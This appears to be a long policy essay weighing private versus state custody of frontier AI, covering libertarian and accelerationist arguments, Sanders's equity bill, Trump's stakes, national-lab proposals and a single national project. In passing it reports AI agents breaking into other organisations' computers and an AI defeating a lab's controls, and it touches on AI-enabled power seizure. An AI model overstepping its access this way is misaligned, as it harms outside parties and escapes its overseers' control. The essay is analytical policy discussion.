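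Companies do not deserve all the credit for the difference. In each private case, a public body that did not run the technology could demand documents and question executives. The Soviet military and the AEC faced no comparable investigator for years, because the officials who would have had to order an inquiry also controlled the secret information. The public depended on émigrés, defectors, journalists and, eventually, a change of government to learn what had happened. This is a reason to keep the investigator separate from the custodian, but not to leave frontier AI to companies that nobody can investigate.

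Firms can also keep secrets for a long time when no accident exposes them. TEPCO, for example, had falsified inspection records since the 1980s. Every regulator in the private cases had a reason to be lenient with the company: a mission to promote the industry, dependence on the company's engineers, or the expense of a shutdown. A state that took over the labs might face similar pressure. The NSA had no shareholders, but it valued the intelligence it gathered with EternalBlue much as Boeing valued its sales.

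### Why these cases can't settle the argument

These cases are well-known failures, not a random sample, and choosing others could reverse the lesson. Tobacco companies hid what they knew about cigarettes for decades. The US Navy, although a secretive military organisation, has run nuclear reactors since the 1950s and says it has never had a reactor accident. Chernobyl would make states look worse, since Soviet designers had known for years about a reactor flaw that they didn't properly explain to the operators.

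The cases also differ in more than ownership. The Soviet Union had no free press or independent courts, so Sverdlovsk is better evidence about dictatorships than about governments in general. An airliner crash is impossible to hide, while a patient injected with plutonium may never know. If states tend to hold the hazards that are easy to hide, state custody will be associated with longer concealment even where it didn't cause the concealment.

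None of the six accidents came close to killing a tenth of humanity, Grey and Segerie's threshold for a catastrophe. Each left people alive to investigate it and a chance to do better next time. Three Mile Island made American reactors safer because the accident was small enough to learn from. A custodian that improves only after failing may do well with reactors but still be a poor choice for a technology whose first major failure could leave no chance to improve.

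Frontier AI began at private companies, whereas governments developed nuclear weapons and industrial anthrax themselves and employed the people who understood them. A government that took over an AI lab today would need engineers who could leave. AI weights resemble the EternalBlue exploit more than a reactor, since a thief can copy them. But Microsoft could fix the flaw that EternalBlue exploited and protect computers that installed the update, while no update can reach a stolen copy of a model.

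## The libertarian and accelerationist case against state control

Some writers accept that companies can fail as badly as Boeing or TEPCO did, and still think it would be worse to put governments in charge of frontier AI. Their case comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. States have armies, police and prisons, and companies do not.
2. Competition corrects a company that serves people badly, but nothing comparable corrects a state monopoly.
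3. A government that takes control in the name of safety tends to keep it after the danger has passed.
4. State custody of frontier AI is therefore more dangerous than private custody.

Few of these writers make all four claims. Libertarians, who want a much smaller state, worry most about force and monopoly. Accelerationists want technology to advance faster and add that delaying it causes deaths. The two groups overlap, but their members disagree about how dangerous AI is.

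### Force and speech

The economist Bryan Caplan, in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), estimates that the twentieth century's most oppressive governments, including those of Russia, Germany and China, killed more than 100 million civilians. Companies have no comparable record of violence, though the World Health Organization estimates that tobacco killed about 100 million people in the same century. Smokers could refuse to buy cigarettes, even if addiction and the companies' lies made that harder, whereas people living under those governments could not refuse the secret police.

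Adam Thierer worries more about censorship than about killing. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that a government with a share in a lab would gain influence over what the lab's models tell people. He cites broadcasting, where American stations need a federal licence. He says the official in charge of licensing threatened to revoke licences over coverage of the Iran war and talk-show hosts' remarks about President Trump.

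David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, warned that a government AI would "curate reality" and could rewrite history or make benefits depend on approved behaviour, as quoted in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026).

Events in 2026 support part of this argument. Officials punished Anthropic even though the government owned none of it and, if Judge Lin is right, they did so partly because of its public statements. But if the government can punish a private company this way, keeping labs private gives them only modest protection.

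AI may also give companies something closer to force. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without any police powers, and the head of a lab might one day use AI to seize power. A libertarian can reply that the state can arrest a lab's executives, and nobody has comparable power over the state. That is true for now, but it depends on the state remaining stronger than any lab.

### Whether competition disciplines the labs

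In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), whose firm invests in AI companies, argues that competition corrects mistakes because a seller must either learn or leave the market when customers stay away. Monopolies and centralized institutions, he writes, can instead say, "We don't care, because we don't have to." He also relies on Hayek's argument that central planners lack the knowledge they would need.

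Thierer adds that officials who owned part of the AI industry would have to pick its winners, so companies would compete to please officials. He cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who observed in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance gradually begins to confuse the public's interest with that of the existing companies. President Carter later put Kahn in charge of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares. Kahn concluded that passengers would benefit only if the board were abolished, and he helped abolish it.

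Airline deregulation is better evidence for freeing prices than for leaving safety to the market. When Congress abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, it left the Federal Aviation Administration in charge of aircraft safety. Passengers can compare fares, but they can't inspect flight-control software, and AI labs' customers are in much the same position. The history of communications is also less one-sided than Thierer suggests. Government protection of the American telephone monopoly supports his argument, but a government lawsuit led to the monopoly's breakup in 1984.

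Few companies sell frontier AI. American antitrust authorities measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of a market and adding the results. Five labs of equal size would score 2,000, above the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market in the authorities' 2023 guidelines. The labs still compete fiercely, but mainly on what their models can do, so each feels unable to slow down alone. This competition can benefit customers while making other people less safe.

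State contracts complicate matters further. OpenAI announced its agreement with the Department of War within hours of Anthropic's refusal. Competition gave the department another supplier, as it is supposed to, but this also meant that one company's refusal did little to restrain the state.

Libertarians can answer that this dependence is what they oppose. CEI's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* argues that once Washington is the labs' customer, regulator and shareholder at once, the difference between public and private decisions begins to disappear. The Cato Institute (2026) reports that the federal government had already taken stakes in more than 20 companies by June. Thierer adds in the R Street Institute's *Statement on the Trump administration’s proposed stake in OpenAI* that unprofitable labs with a government shareholder might expect a rescue if the AI boom ended.

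The answer is consistent, but it creates difficulties for the libertarian case. If today's labs are already entangled with the state, they are not the free market that the argument defends, and their conduct is weak evidence of how such a market would behave. Libertarians would also have to explain how an army could buy frontier AI without becoming a very powerful customer. Thierer hopes that new companies will keep the industry open, and notes that few people had heard of some leading labs a few years ago. Newcomers may find it harder to repeat that rise when a single lab can commit hundreds of billions of dollars to compute.

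Voters can remove a democratic government and judges can overrule it, so the claim that nothing comparable corrects a state is too strong for democracies. These remedies are often slow, as the 20 years Congress took to split the Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs suggest. Secrecy can stop them from working at all, which makes the claim much closer to the truth for a classified AI project than for an ordinary regulator.

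### Speed and irreversible harm

In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", Marc Andreessen believes that slowing AI would let people die from diseases and accidents that better AI could prevent. He calls such deaths "a form of murder". He gives little argument for this and does not estimate the risk of not slowing AI. He lists "existential risk" among the names used for what he calls a campaign to demoralize society.

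About 60 million people die each year. If AI would prevent all of those deaths, which is a very generous assumption, and a one-year pause would delay this by a year, the pause would result in 60 million deaths, or about 0.75% of the 8 billion people alive. It would still save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the threshold falls to about 0.075 points. Andreessen has to argue either that the risk is smaller than this or that a pause wouldn't reduce it.

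Counting future generations greatly lowers the threshold. In *The Case for Tyranny*, the libertarian philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) imagines humanity lasting another million years, with 8 billion people alive at a time, each living 80 years. That makes 100 trillion future lives, so even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 100 million lives. Many people doubt that merely possible lives should count in this way, but the calculation about a pause doesn't depend on counting them.

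Andreessen also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors capture only about 2% of the value their technology creates. If that holds for AI, a lab that considers only its own profit will develop useful systems too slowly. But Andreessen doesn't weigh the benefits to others against the harm from an AI disaster, most of which would also fall on people outside the lab.

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the chip company Extropic, started the movement known as effective accelerationism, or e/acc, under the name Beff Jezos. Andreessen lists Beff Jezos among his "patron saints". Verdon has argued in interviews for decentralization, because he thinks exclusive control of powerful AI by a few institutions would be more dangerous than wide access to it. In 2022 he and a co-author described the growth of intelligence as a tendency of the universe that people should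 help along, and said they had no particular allegiance to biological life. Someone with that view might not regard the replacement of people by machines as a catastrophe, but Andreessen can't take that position, because he insists that the machines work for us.

Competition corrects mistakes by letting customers leave the companies that make them. It can deal with a chatbot that gives bad advice, and perhaps with a lab that leaks its customers' data, but not with a mistake that causes human extinction, because no customers would be left. The best reply is that a state project could make the same mistake. That is a good reason not to trust a state project, but it doesn't support the claim that competition would prevent the mistake.

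### Control that outlasts the danger

Sacks thinks AI executives brought the threat of nationalization on their own labs by stressing the technology's enormous risks without explaining its benefits, which made public ownership appealing even to conservatives. He said he could "almost" support nationalization as a "stupidity tax". Thierer similarly observes that calls for nationalization followed the release of ChatGPT and returned after Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was too powerful for immediate release.

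This may well be right about public opinion, but it doesn't affect whether the warnings were true. A lab that believed its warnings but kept quiet would be exposing people to a danger without their knowledge. Sacks's complaint is more persuasive when executives exaggerate, and Ma reports that Altman and Amodei both withdrew earlier predictions of massive job losses as they prepared to take their companies public.

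Governments sometimes keep emergency powers for too long. After the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. A federal privacy board reported in 2014 that it had found no terrorism investigation in which the programme made a concrete difference. Congress ended the programme only in 2015, two years after a contractor revealed it to the press.

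American controls on AI have so far been much easier to remove. The reporting duties President Biden imposed lasted 15 months. The government let Anthropic's models return after 18 days, but officials could withdraw them again. An expiry date on that power would meet part of the libertarian objection, because officials would have to persuade Congress that the danger still existed to keep it.

### World government and surveillance

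The fear of permanent control is strongest when the controller is a world government. In a 2005 Econlib summary of his argument, Caplan asks whether the main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were short-lived by nature or by luck. He thinks their weak point was succession. Such a regime needs new leaders who believe in it as firmly as the old ones did. But to keep up with freer rivals, it has to let its future leaders learn about the outside world, which weakens their belief.

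A totalitarian world government would have no rivals, so it could keep everyone ignorant of anything better. Caplan therefore considers movement towards world government the main political danger. He sees the main technological danger in anything that solves the problem of succession. AI might solve it, since a system trained to pursue a ruler's aims would not grow old or abandon those aims.

The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* points out that people could not escape a world government by moving abroad. A writer at The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, nevertheless puts the chance that such a government would become totalitarian within a century or two at far less than 50%. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, stable totalitarianism would be difficult to achieve because a regime would have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate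 outside competition, internal resistance and political change.

The investor Peter Thiel has made the argument in religious terms. In a 2025 interview with The New York Times, he suggested that the Antichrist would take power by talking constantly about existential risk and offering world government as the remedy. One of his examples was a global authority that logged every keystroke to stop anyone from programming a dangerous AI. His interviewer asked whether such a tyrant would use the technology that Thiel was funding. The question was fair, because Thiel co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and police forces.

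Thiel's example resembles a scenario that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2019. Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that, if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually discover something that makes the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless policing and international government become much stronger. Suppose anyone could make a weapon that destroys a city. If one person in a million wanted to destroy one and could not be deterred, there would be about 8,000 such people worldwide, and stopping half of them would hardly help.

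Bostrom imagined a "high-tech panopticon" for such a world. Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, and software would alert human officers to suspicious behaviour. He estimated that it would cost $140 a person each year, less than 1% of the world's economic output.

Critics sometimes treat Bostrom's discussion of surveillance as a recommendation. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that Bostrom called such surveillance necessary only for certain dangers, such as a biological weapon that one person could use to kill billions. Bostrom also warned that political progress might end for good if an ideology or special interest captured a world government, and he gave no overall verdict. He and Caplan fear the same kind of tyranny. Their followers disagree about whether it is more likely than the disasters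 that world government could prevent, and nobody has a good way to measure either probability.

Controlling frontier AI does not yet require anything like the panopticon, because training the most capable models takes large data centres, which a government can inspect without watching anyone's home. This would change if a person could build or run an equally dangerous system on ordinary equipment. People who fear mass surveillance therefore have a reason to want the most dangerous AI to stay in data centres that governments can inspect.

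### Defence as an alternative

Huemer found the case for surveillance hard to answer and asked his readers for a better idea. He argued that technology lets people do more at less cost, and that almost any powerful tool can be used to do harm. Eventually one person might be able to destroy everything, and among 8 billion people someone would want to. He doubted that defences could keep up. During the Cold War, the US defence secretary Robert McNamara told the Soviets that the United States would respond to a missile shield by building more missiles, because missiles cost less than the means to stop them.

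Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is more hopeful about defence. In *d/acc* (2025), named for his programme of "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", he proposes speeding up technologies that protect people without giving more power to a central authority. In his example, a future city contains an outbreak of a new virus using air filters, cheap breath tests and vaccine instructions that any modern hospital can follow, without lockdowns or surveillance.

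Buterin shares the accelerationists' fear of central control because central authorities are often the source of the danger. He thinks armed forces are the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe and expects governments to exempt them from any safety law. But he criticizes people who would decentralize technology without caring whether it favours attack or defence. If attacking is easier, he argues, the result is either a catastrophe or a protector who takes power permanently, which is the outcome libertarians most want to avoid.

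He admits that the strongest objection to his programme is about time. Filters and secure software might take decades to spread, while superintelligent AI could arrive within a few years. Defences against a virus are also easier to imagine than defences against a system that plans better than the people defending themselves.

### Open weights

Accelerationists often want labs to publish their models' weights, so that no government or company can decide who may use them. When Anthropic's models went offline in June, users everywhere lost access at once. The government could not have done that to a model already on thousands of private computers. Outside researchers can also study published weights without the developer's permission. Thierer, in an essay for the R Street Institute, treats a variety of models as a safeguard against official control of information.

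The same facts make misuse harder to stop. If 100 million people used an open model and one in a million of them wanted to commit a massacre, 100 potential mass murderers would have the model, and no developer could cut them off. How much harm they could do would depend on what else they needed, such as laboratory skills or materials.

Publishing weights probably spreads the ability to do harm more evenly than it spreads power. An attacker may need only one copy of a model, while citizens who want to resist a government would need compute to rival the state's, because a ministry with a million chips can run vastly more copies of the same model than a person with one. Supporters of open weights can reply that citizens without any model would be weaker still, and that a hospital could use an open model to find the flaws in its own computers. This reply is strong for models that help defenders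 at least as much as attackers, but weak for a model that could help design an epidemic.

### Liability, general law and a pause

One can oppose state control without opposing all law. Thierer prefers broad taxes and generally applicable regulation to government ownership. In *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington*, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) suggest wider private ownership as a remedy if too few people share in the wealth from AI. Andreessen's manifesto is less helpful because it proposes no rule for who should pay when an AI system harms a stranger.

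General laws give officials fewer chances to favour or punish a particular company, but don't eliminate those chances. For example, the government used general procurement laws against Anthropic. A law that is safe in Thierer's sense would also need narrow definitions and a court willing to enforce them.

Buterin likes liability because it doesn't depend on guesses about what dangerous AI will look like. He contrasts it with California's SB 1047, which would have covered models that cost more than $100m to train. The Chinese lab DeepSeek soon trained a leading model for a reported $6m, far below that threshold. Buterin would hold users liable first, because they decide what the AI does, but also deployers and developers, because users often can't pay. Companies that keep more control over a model would have to accept more responsibility for it.

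He also suggests making people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would encourage everyone to secure their computers, but it could also bankrupt a hospital for failing to keep out an AI that had defeated OpenAI's controls. Like every form of liability, it would do little about armed forces.

If liability were not enough, Buterin would support being able to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years. In one design, each industrial AI chip would stop working unless it received signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so the bodies could not shut down one country's data centres and spare another's. Any one body could stop all the chips by refusing to sign.

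The design addresses the libertarian fear of favouritism better than an ordinary licence would, and it does not affect home computers. But chipmakers would have little reason to install such a switch unless governments required it, and governments would also have to deal with the chips companies already own.

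## The case for taking frontier AI out of private hands

People who want to take frontier AI out of private hands also fear unchecked power, but they think a few companies already have it. Their argument has four premises. A disaster with frontier AI could harm everyone, including people who never used it. Nobody elected the executives who decide to take that risk. The labs' incentives and record show that they can't manage the technology safely. And voters can at least remove public officials who handle it badly. Advocates conclude that public bodies should take over some or all of the labs' powers.

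Some lab leaders share the concern behind the second premise. *First, Do No Harm* (2026), the AI plan from Abdul El-Sayed's Michigan Senate campaign, quotes Dario Amodei as "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies". But the owners of chemical plants are also unelected, and governments usually regulate the plants without buying them. The third premise has better support. Competition weakened the labs' promises in 2026, and both OpenAI and Anthropic took months to understand that their agents were getting into other people's computers.

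The fourth premise is the weakest. Americans elect a president only every four years, while labs release new models every few months. Americans are also only about 4% of the people a global catastrophe would threaten, and someone in Nigeria has no more say over the US government than over OpenAI.

### Catastrophe, wealth and democracy

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman bases his case mainly on the risk of catastrophe. He cites Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who thinks there is more than a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade. Ackerman adds that outsiders can't see into the labs, so they can't tell whether the companies are building something that could cause human extinction or exaggerating to attract investors. This uncertainty is a good reason to inspect the labs in either case, but a reason to seize them only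 if the danger is real.

Ackerman also attacks a draft bill from Anthropic under which regulators would block models that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1bn of damage. He treats this as permission to kill up to 50 people. That seems unfair, since a threshold for blocking a release doesn't make smaller harms lawful. But the bill does show a lab helping to decide when regulators may block its models.

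The argument from wealth is that the public deserves a share of the labs' proceeds because the labs built their models from other people's work. Senator Bernie Sanders makes this case in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, saying that they used books, songs, journalism and conversations mostly without permission or payment. People who make this argument mostly disagree about how large the public's share should be. Hill and Menke calculate in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* that a 5% stake in six leading AI companies would be worth about $800bn and could yield $1.4 trillion over ten years. They consider that far too little, because Social Security alone will need an extra $2.6 trillion by 2032. Someone who cared only about sharing the wealth could accept non-voting shares or an ordinary tax.

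El-Sayed argues mainly from democracy, which requires giving the public votes and board seats as well as money. Sanders uses all three arguments. They partly conflict, because preventing a catastrophe may require slowing AI down, while the public's shares are worth more if AI grows quickly.

### Sanders's half share

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the US Senate on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on large AI companies, payable in new shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*, a critique from a free-market think tank, explains that a company with 100 shares would create another 100 and give them to the Treasury, so a 20% owner would then own 10%. Whenever the company issued more shares, including to its staff, it would have to give the public an equal number.

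The tax would apply to companies that earn more than $200m a year from AI data centres, computing hardware, advanced robotics or AI services. "AI services" means models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 reporting rules. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business, so Google would have to split its AI work from its search engine.

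*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, puts the public's half of the companies at $7 trillion, which implies a combined value of about $14 trillion. Investors valued OpenAI at $852bn in March, so much of the fund would probably consist of shares in chipmakers and data-centre companies.

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the public's shares and choose its representatives on company boards. The president would appoint the commissioners, subject to Senate confirmation. Four would come from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and three from lists supplied by the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to the same party. The commission would have to promote public safety, worker welfare, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The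 board representatives could put these goals ahead of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for doing so.

The fund would receive half of every class of shares, including those with extra votes. If Meta's separated AI business kept Meta's share structure, Mark Zuckerberg's share of the votes would fall from three-fifths to about three-tenths, and he could no longer outvote all other shareholders combined.

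Sanders wants "equal representation" on each board so that the government can block harmful decisions. Public directors with half the seats could block anything that needed the board's approval, but they would not have a majority. If the board split evenly over whether to halt a training run that had already begun, the run would presumably continue. El-Sayed wants the public to choose 50% of the seats plus one, which would let public directors order a halt. Under Sanders's bill, the fund would get a majority only in a company that underpaid its tax, because the penalty would raise the fund's share to 60%.

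The bill would also forbid the commission from using its votes in ways that coordinate the conduct of competing companies. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this ban when every representative has the same goals. Each lab is afraid to slow down alone, and an owner of half of every lab would be unusually well placed to slow them all down together. But a company that objected could argue that the ban made this illegal, which seems a more serious problem than enforcement.

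According to Munis's *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’* (2026), Sanders had no cosponsors when he introduced the bill. The Senate referred it to the Finance Committee the same day, the last action listed by BillTrack50 (2026). It had not become law by early December, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sanders could reintroduce it in the new Democratic Congress, but President Trump could veto it.

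### Trump's minority stakes and golden shares

Trump has talked about the government owning part of the labs but has said little about controlling them. On 5 June he said the government might take stakes in AI companies and give the public "a partnership in this revolution". Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026) reports that Sam Altman had privately been suggesting a government stake to officials for months. In July OpenAI reportedly proposed giving the government a 5% stake, then worth about $42.6bn. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) describes this as Trump demanding a cut in return for not attacking the companies.

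When TIME later asked Trump about government stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he replied "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. His model is the Intel deal, in which the government paid $8.9bn for about 9.9% of the shares and got no board seat. A stake like that would transfer none of the six powers of custody. The administration had announced no stake in a frontier lab by early December. In late November, though, Trump said it was "probably not too late" to buy into Nvidia, as IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026) reports.

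CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that the White House was instrumental in reinstating Jensen Huang as Nvidia's chief executive, even though it had no stake in the company.

The U.S. government has held a golden share in U.S. Steel since 2025, and Trump personally exercises its veto powers while he is president. In September 2025, the company dropped a plan to stop processing steel at an Illinois plant after officials reportedly threatened to use the veto. A golden share can therefore change what a company does, but a president may use it to save jobs as readily as to protect national security.

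A golden share in a lab could carry a safety veto over training runs above a set amount of compute, new releases and the publication of weights. The holder would need access to the lab's test results, and the veto would have to cover continuing a run as well as starting one. If the share paid no dividend, the holder would have no financial reason to approve a dangerous model. The government is not known to hold a golden share in any frontier lab.

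### National labs and confiscation

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security researcher Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders propose turning AI labs into government agencies if they go bankrupt. National laboratories overseen by Congress would do the research, and local or regional bodies would run the data centres much as they run water and electricity. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI labs.

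This would transfer all six powers and might cost little, because bankrupt companies are cheap. But bankruptcy is a poor test of danger, since a lab on the verge of superintelligence would probably find investors and a harmless one might go under. Investors had not abandoned the labs by December, when Anthropic had just completed its record share sale. Schneier and his co-author think the two companies are unsustainable but give no date for their collapse. They also call the pursuit of artificial general intelligence fanciful, so they have less reason than Ackerman to hurry.

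Ackerman thinks the government should take over the labs without waiting and pay their owners nothing. He suggests using the Defense Production Act against them. He wrote his second essay after readers mistook the first for a call to bail out the labs. One reader told him how much France had paid the owners of companies it nationalized in the 1980s.

That law looks unsuitable, because Congress let the original act's power to requisition property expire in 1953. A year earlier, the Supreme Court had ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. Ackerman's plan would need at least a new statute.

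Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, included language on nationalization in a 2026 draft AI bill. The language resembles a 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which would have the Department of Energy test advanced systems and develop options for managing superintelligence, potentially including nationalization. Asking officials to consider a takeover doesn't give them the power to carry one out, but it shows that the idea isn't confined to the left.

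| Proposal | Powers it would transfer | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders: half of all shares and equal board representation | A veto over training, release and use where these need board approval; some inspection through directors | In committee; lapses on 3 January |
| El-Sayed: public majority on boards | Potentially all six, through control of the company | Campaign plan |
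| Trump: minority stakes | None, if they follow the Intel model | Under discussion |
| Golden share with a safety veto | Part of release and stop authority | None known in a frontier lab |
| Schneier and Nathan Sanders: failed labs become national labs | All six | Published proposal; neither lab has failed |
| Ackerman: confiscation | All six | Published proposal; probably needs a new law |

### Whether an owner would regulate less

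A government that earns money from a lab may be reluctant to stop it. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute doubts that an owner can regulate neutrally (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). Japan's finance ministry, for example, owns about a third of Japan Tobacco and also oversees the tobacco business. Japan had no national penalties for smoking in restaurants until 2020, though state ownership may not be the only reason.

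Sanders's bill would give voters a financial interest in the labs' success too. The fund could pay out 5% of its value each year, or about $350bn at first, which his office says could provide more than $1,000 per person. Sanders wants Americans to be able to slow AI down, but if a pause cut the fund's value by a fifth, a $1,000 payment would fall to $800.

There may be no money for the payments. Many labs lose money, and the bill says the fund need not sell its shares to make payments. When reporters asked what would happen if the companies remained unprofitable, Sanders replied, "We will see what happens." A commission under pressure to fund the cheques might push the labs to earn more, strengthening the profit incentive that public ownership was supposed to weaken.

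Advocates can reply that the government already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax and still regulates companies. Private shareholders also want profits, and nobody requires them to promote public safety. The bill also bars the fund from bailing out failing companies. These are good arguments for preferring half-public labs to wholly private ones, but they are less persuasive against an independent regulator that owns no shares.

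### Whether the president would gain too much power

The commission's independence would depend on who chooses its members. If one party held the White House and both chambers of Congress, its leaders would write both lists of candidates and choose from them. They could appoint four party members, enough for a majority, and three sympathetic outsiders.

The president could remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025 even though the law protecting them used the same words. If courts did not enforce the commissioners' protection, the president could influence half the votes in every large AI company.

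Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026) warns that governments use public wealth funds for political ends. Its worst examples, Russia and Iran, are better evidence about dictatorships than about public funds. Norway is a fairer comparison. Its politicians debate which companies are ethical enough for the national fund, but supporters of democratic control might welcome that debate.

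The advocates' better reply is that the bill contains safeguards missing from Trump's deals. The commission would publish its votes every quarter, and commissioners could not own shares in AI companies. Under a Republican president and a Democratic Congress, as in 2027, neither party could fill the seats alone. The administration, by contrast, acquired its stakes without congressional approval, DeHaven told CBS News. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* adds that the legal authority for the structures of many of the deals is untested.

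### Staff and compensation

A government can seize a lab's weights and computers, but it can't make the researchers stay. OpenAI's staff showed how much that matters when they threatened to leave over Altman's dismissal. Schneier and his co-author would cut the highest salaries to civil-service levels, and say that employees who object can go elsewhere if the remaining private labs still pay more. Losing staff might suit someone who wanted AI to slow down, but safety researchers could leave too, and rivals would gain whatever the departing staff knew.

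Sanders's bill would not change salaries at the labs, so it would probably drive away fewer people. The commission would have more trouble hiring its own experts, because the bill caps their pay at a federal rate below $200,000 a year. Those experts would have to question engineers who earn many times as much.

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. At the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was seeking in the autumn, buying the company would cost about seven times the federal research budget. Sanders would take half a company's shares and votes, but he tries to avoid this cost by calling the transfer a tax, since the government owes no compensation for an ordinary tax. In 1916, however, the Supreme Court left room to strike down a tax so arbitrary that it amounts to confiscation, and a court might see his tax that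 way.

Sanders replies that the labs took the public's work first and the public is reclaiming it. That may justify a large payment from the labs, but a judge couldn't use it to determine how much any particular shareholder owes. The government could avoid most of the problem by taking fewer powers. It would rarely owe compensation for halting a dangerous training run under a general safety law.

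### What follows if the labs are unfit

If the labs can't hold frontier AI safely, someone else should be able to overrule them, but that doesn't mean the state could hold it safely. A government that takes over a lab has to guard the weights, keep the engineers and resist using the system against its rivals or citizens. Stopping a lab also takes judgement and technical knowledge, but an agency can order a halt without being able to train a model.

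El-Sayed's plan includes an agency that would evaluate frontier models before deployment, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medicines. If the agency could also examine models during training and halt their development, it would address most of the argument from catastrophe. Taxes could address much of the argument from wealth. Supporters of the argument from democracy want more than this, because they want the public to help decide what the labs build as well as what they must not build. Congress could set some of those limits by law, though more slowly than a board could.

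Advocates of public ownership have a serious objection to relying on regulators, which is that AI companies can spend huge sums to defeat candidates who support regulation. Sanders says this gives the companies "a gun at our heads". A public director, by contrast, would already have a vote when a lab's plans reached the board. But the companies could spend the same money to influence who sits on the commission, and directors depend on managers for information, as OpenAI's board did. Public ownership would be easier to justify if a lab evaded or defied a lawful order to stop.

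## One national project, several labs or an international consortium

Public ownership would not by itself change how many labs there are. Sanders's fund would own half of every large AI company but leave the companies separate. A president could also help one private company absorb its rivals without the government owning any of it. A government can run competing laboratories. In 1952 the United States opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, to compete with the one at Los Alamos, and the two still review each other's designs. A project is centralized if only one body trains the most capable models in a country or bloc, whoever owns it.

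### The case for a single American project

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would be running what he called "the Project" by 2027 or 2028. In his scenario the leading labs and cloud companies form a joint venture with the government, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. He compared the arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with contractors such as Lockheed Martin, and didn't think it mattered much whether the state formally owned the venture.

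Aschenbrenner doubted that start-ups could protect their model weights from Chinese intelligence without security like that of a weapons programme. He also thought that a single project could use an American lead to work on safety, but that competing labs would be too rushed to do so. He trusted elections, courts and the military chain of command more than the private judgement of a chief executive.

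In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to pursue AGI. It wanted Congress to fund leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies through multi-year contracts, and the Pentagon to give AI equipment its highest priority rating. The commission didn't ask the companies to merge, so its plan could have left the country with several better-funded labs still racing one another.

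### Racing and security under one project

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research nonprofit Forethought, compares one project with several. Hadshar and Davidson later co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*.

A merger would end the race between American labs, but teams inside a single project might still race one another. Hadshar and Davidson add that regulation could slow several labs down together, and that competition gives labs reasons to look for faults in rival systems and to publish safety research. They are therefore comparing a single project with several well-regulated ones, though they acknowledge that regulation may fail. This comparison favors several projects because it assumes effective regulation, and the United States still had no binding federal safety law for frontier labs in late 2026.

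A single US project could lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. Pooling American compute would probably speed up the leading project, and a longer lead would give it more time to pause. But a single project would also be more bureaucratic and might try fewer ideas. China could respond by merging its own labs, or by blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips.

Security is a better argument for centralization. A single project has fewer systems to defend, while a thief facing five labs with similar models only needs to break into the least secure one. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reported that no company had reached even the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but not the best state hackers. The highest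 levels can require windowless rooms, bans on personal devices and intrusive vetting. Belfield thinks no lab would accept all such measures unless its competitors had to as well.

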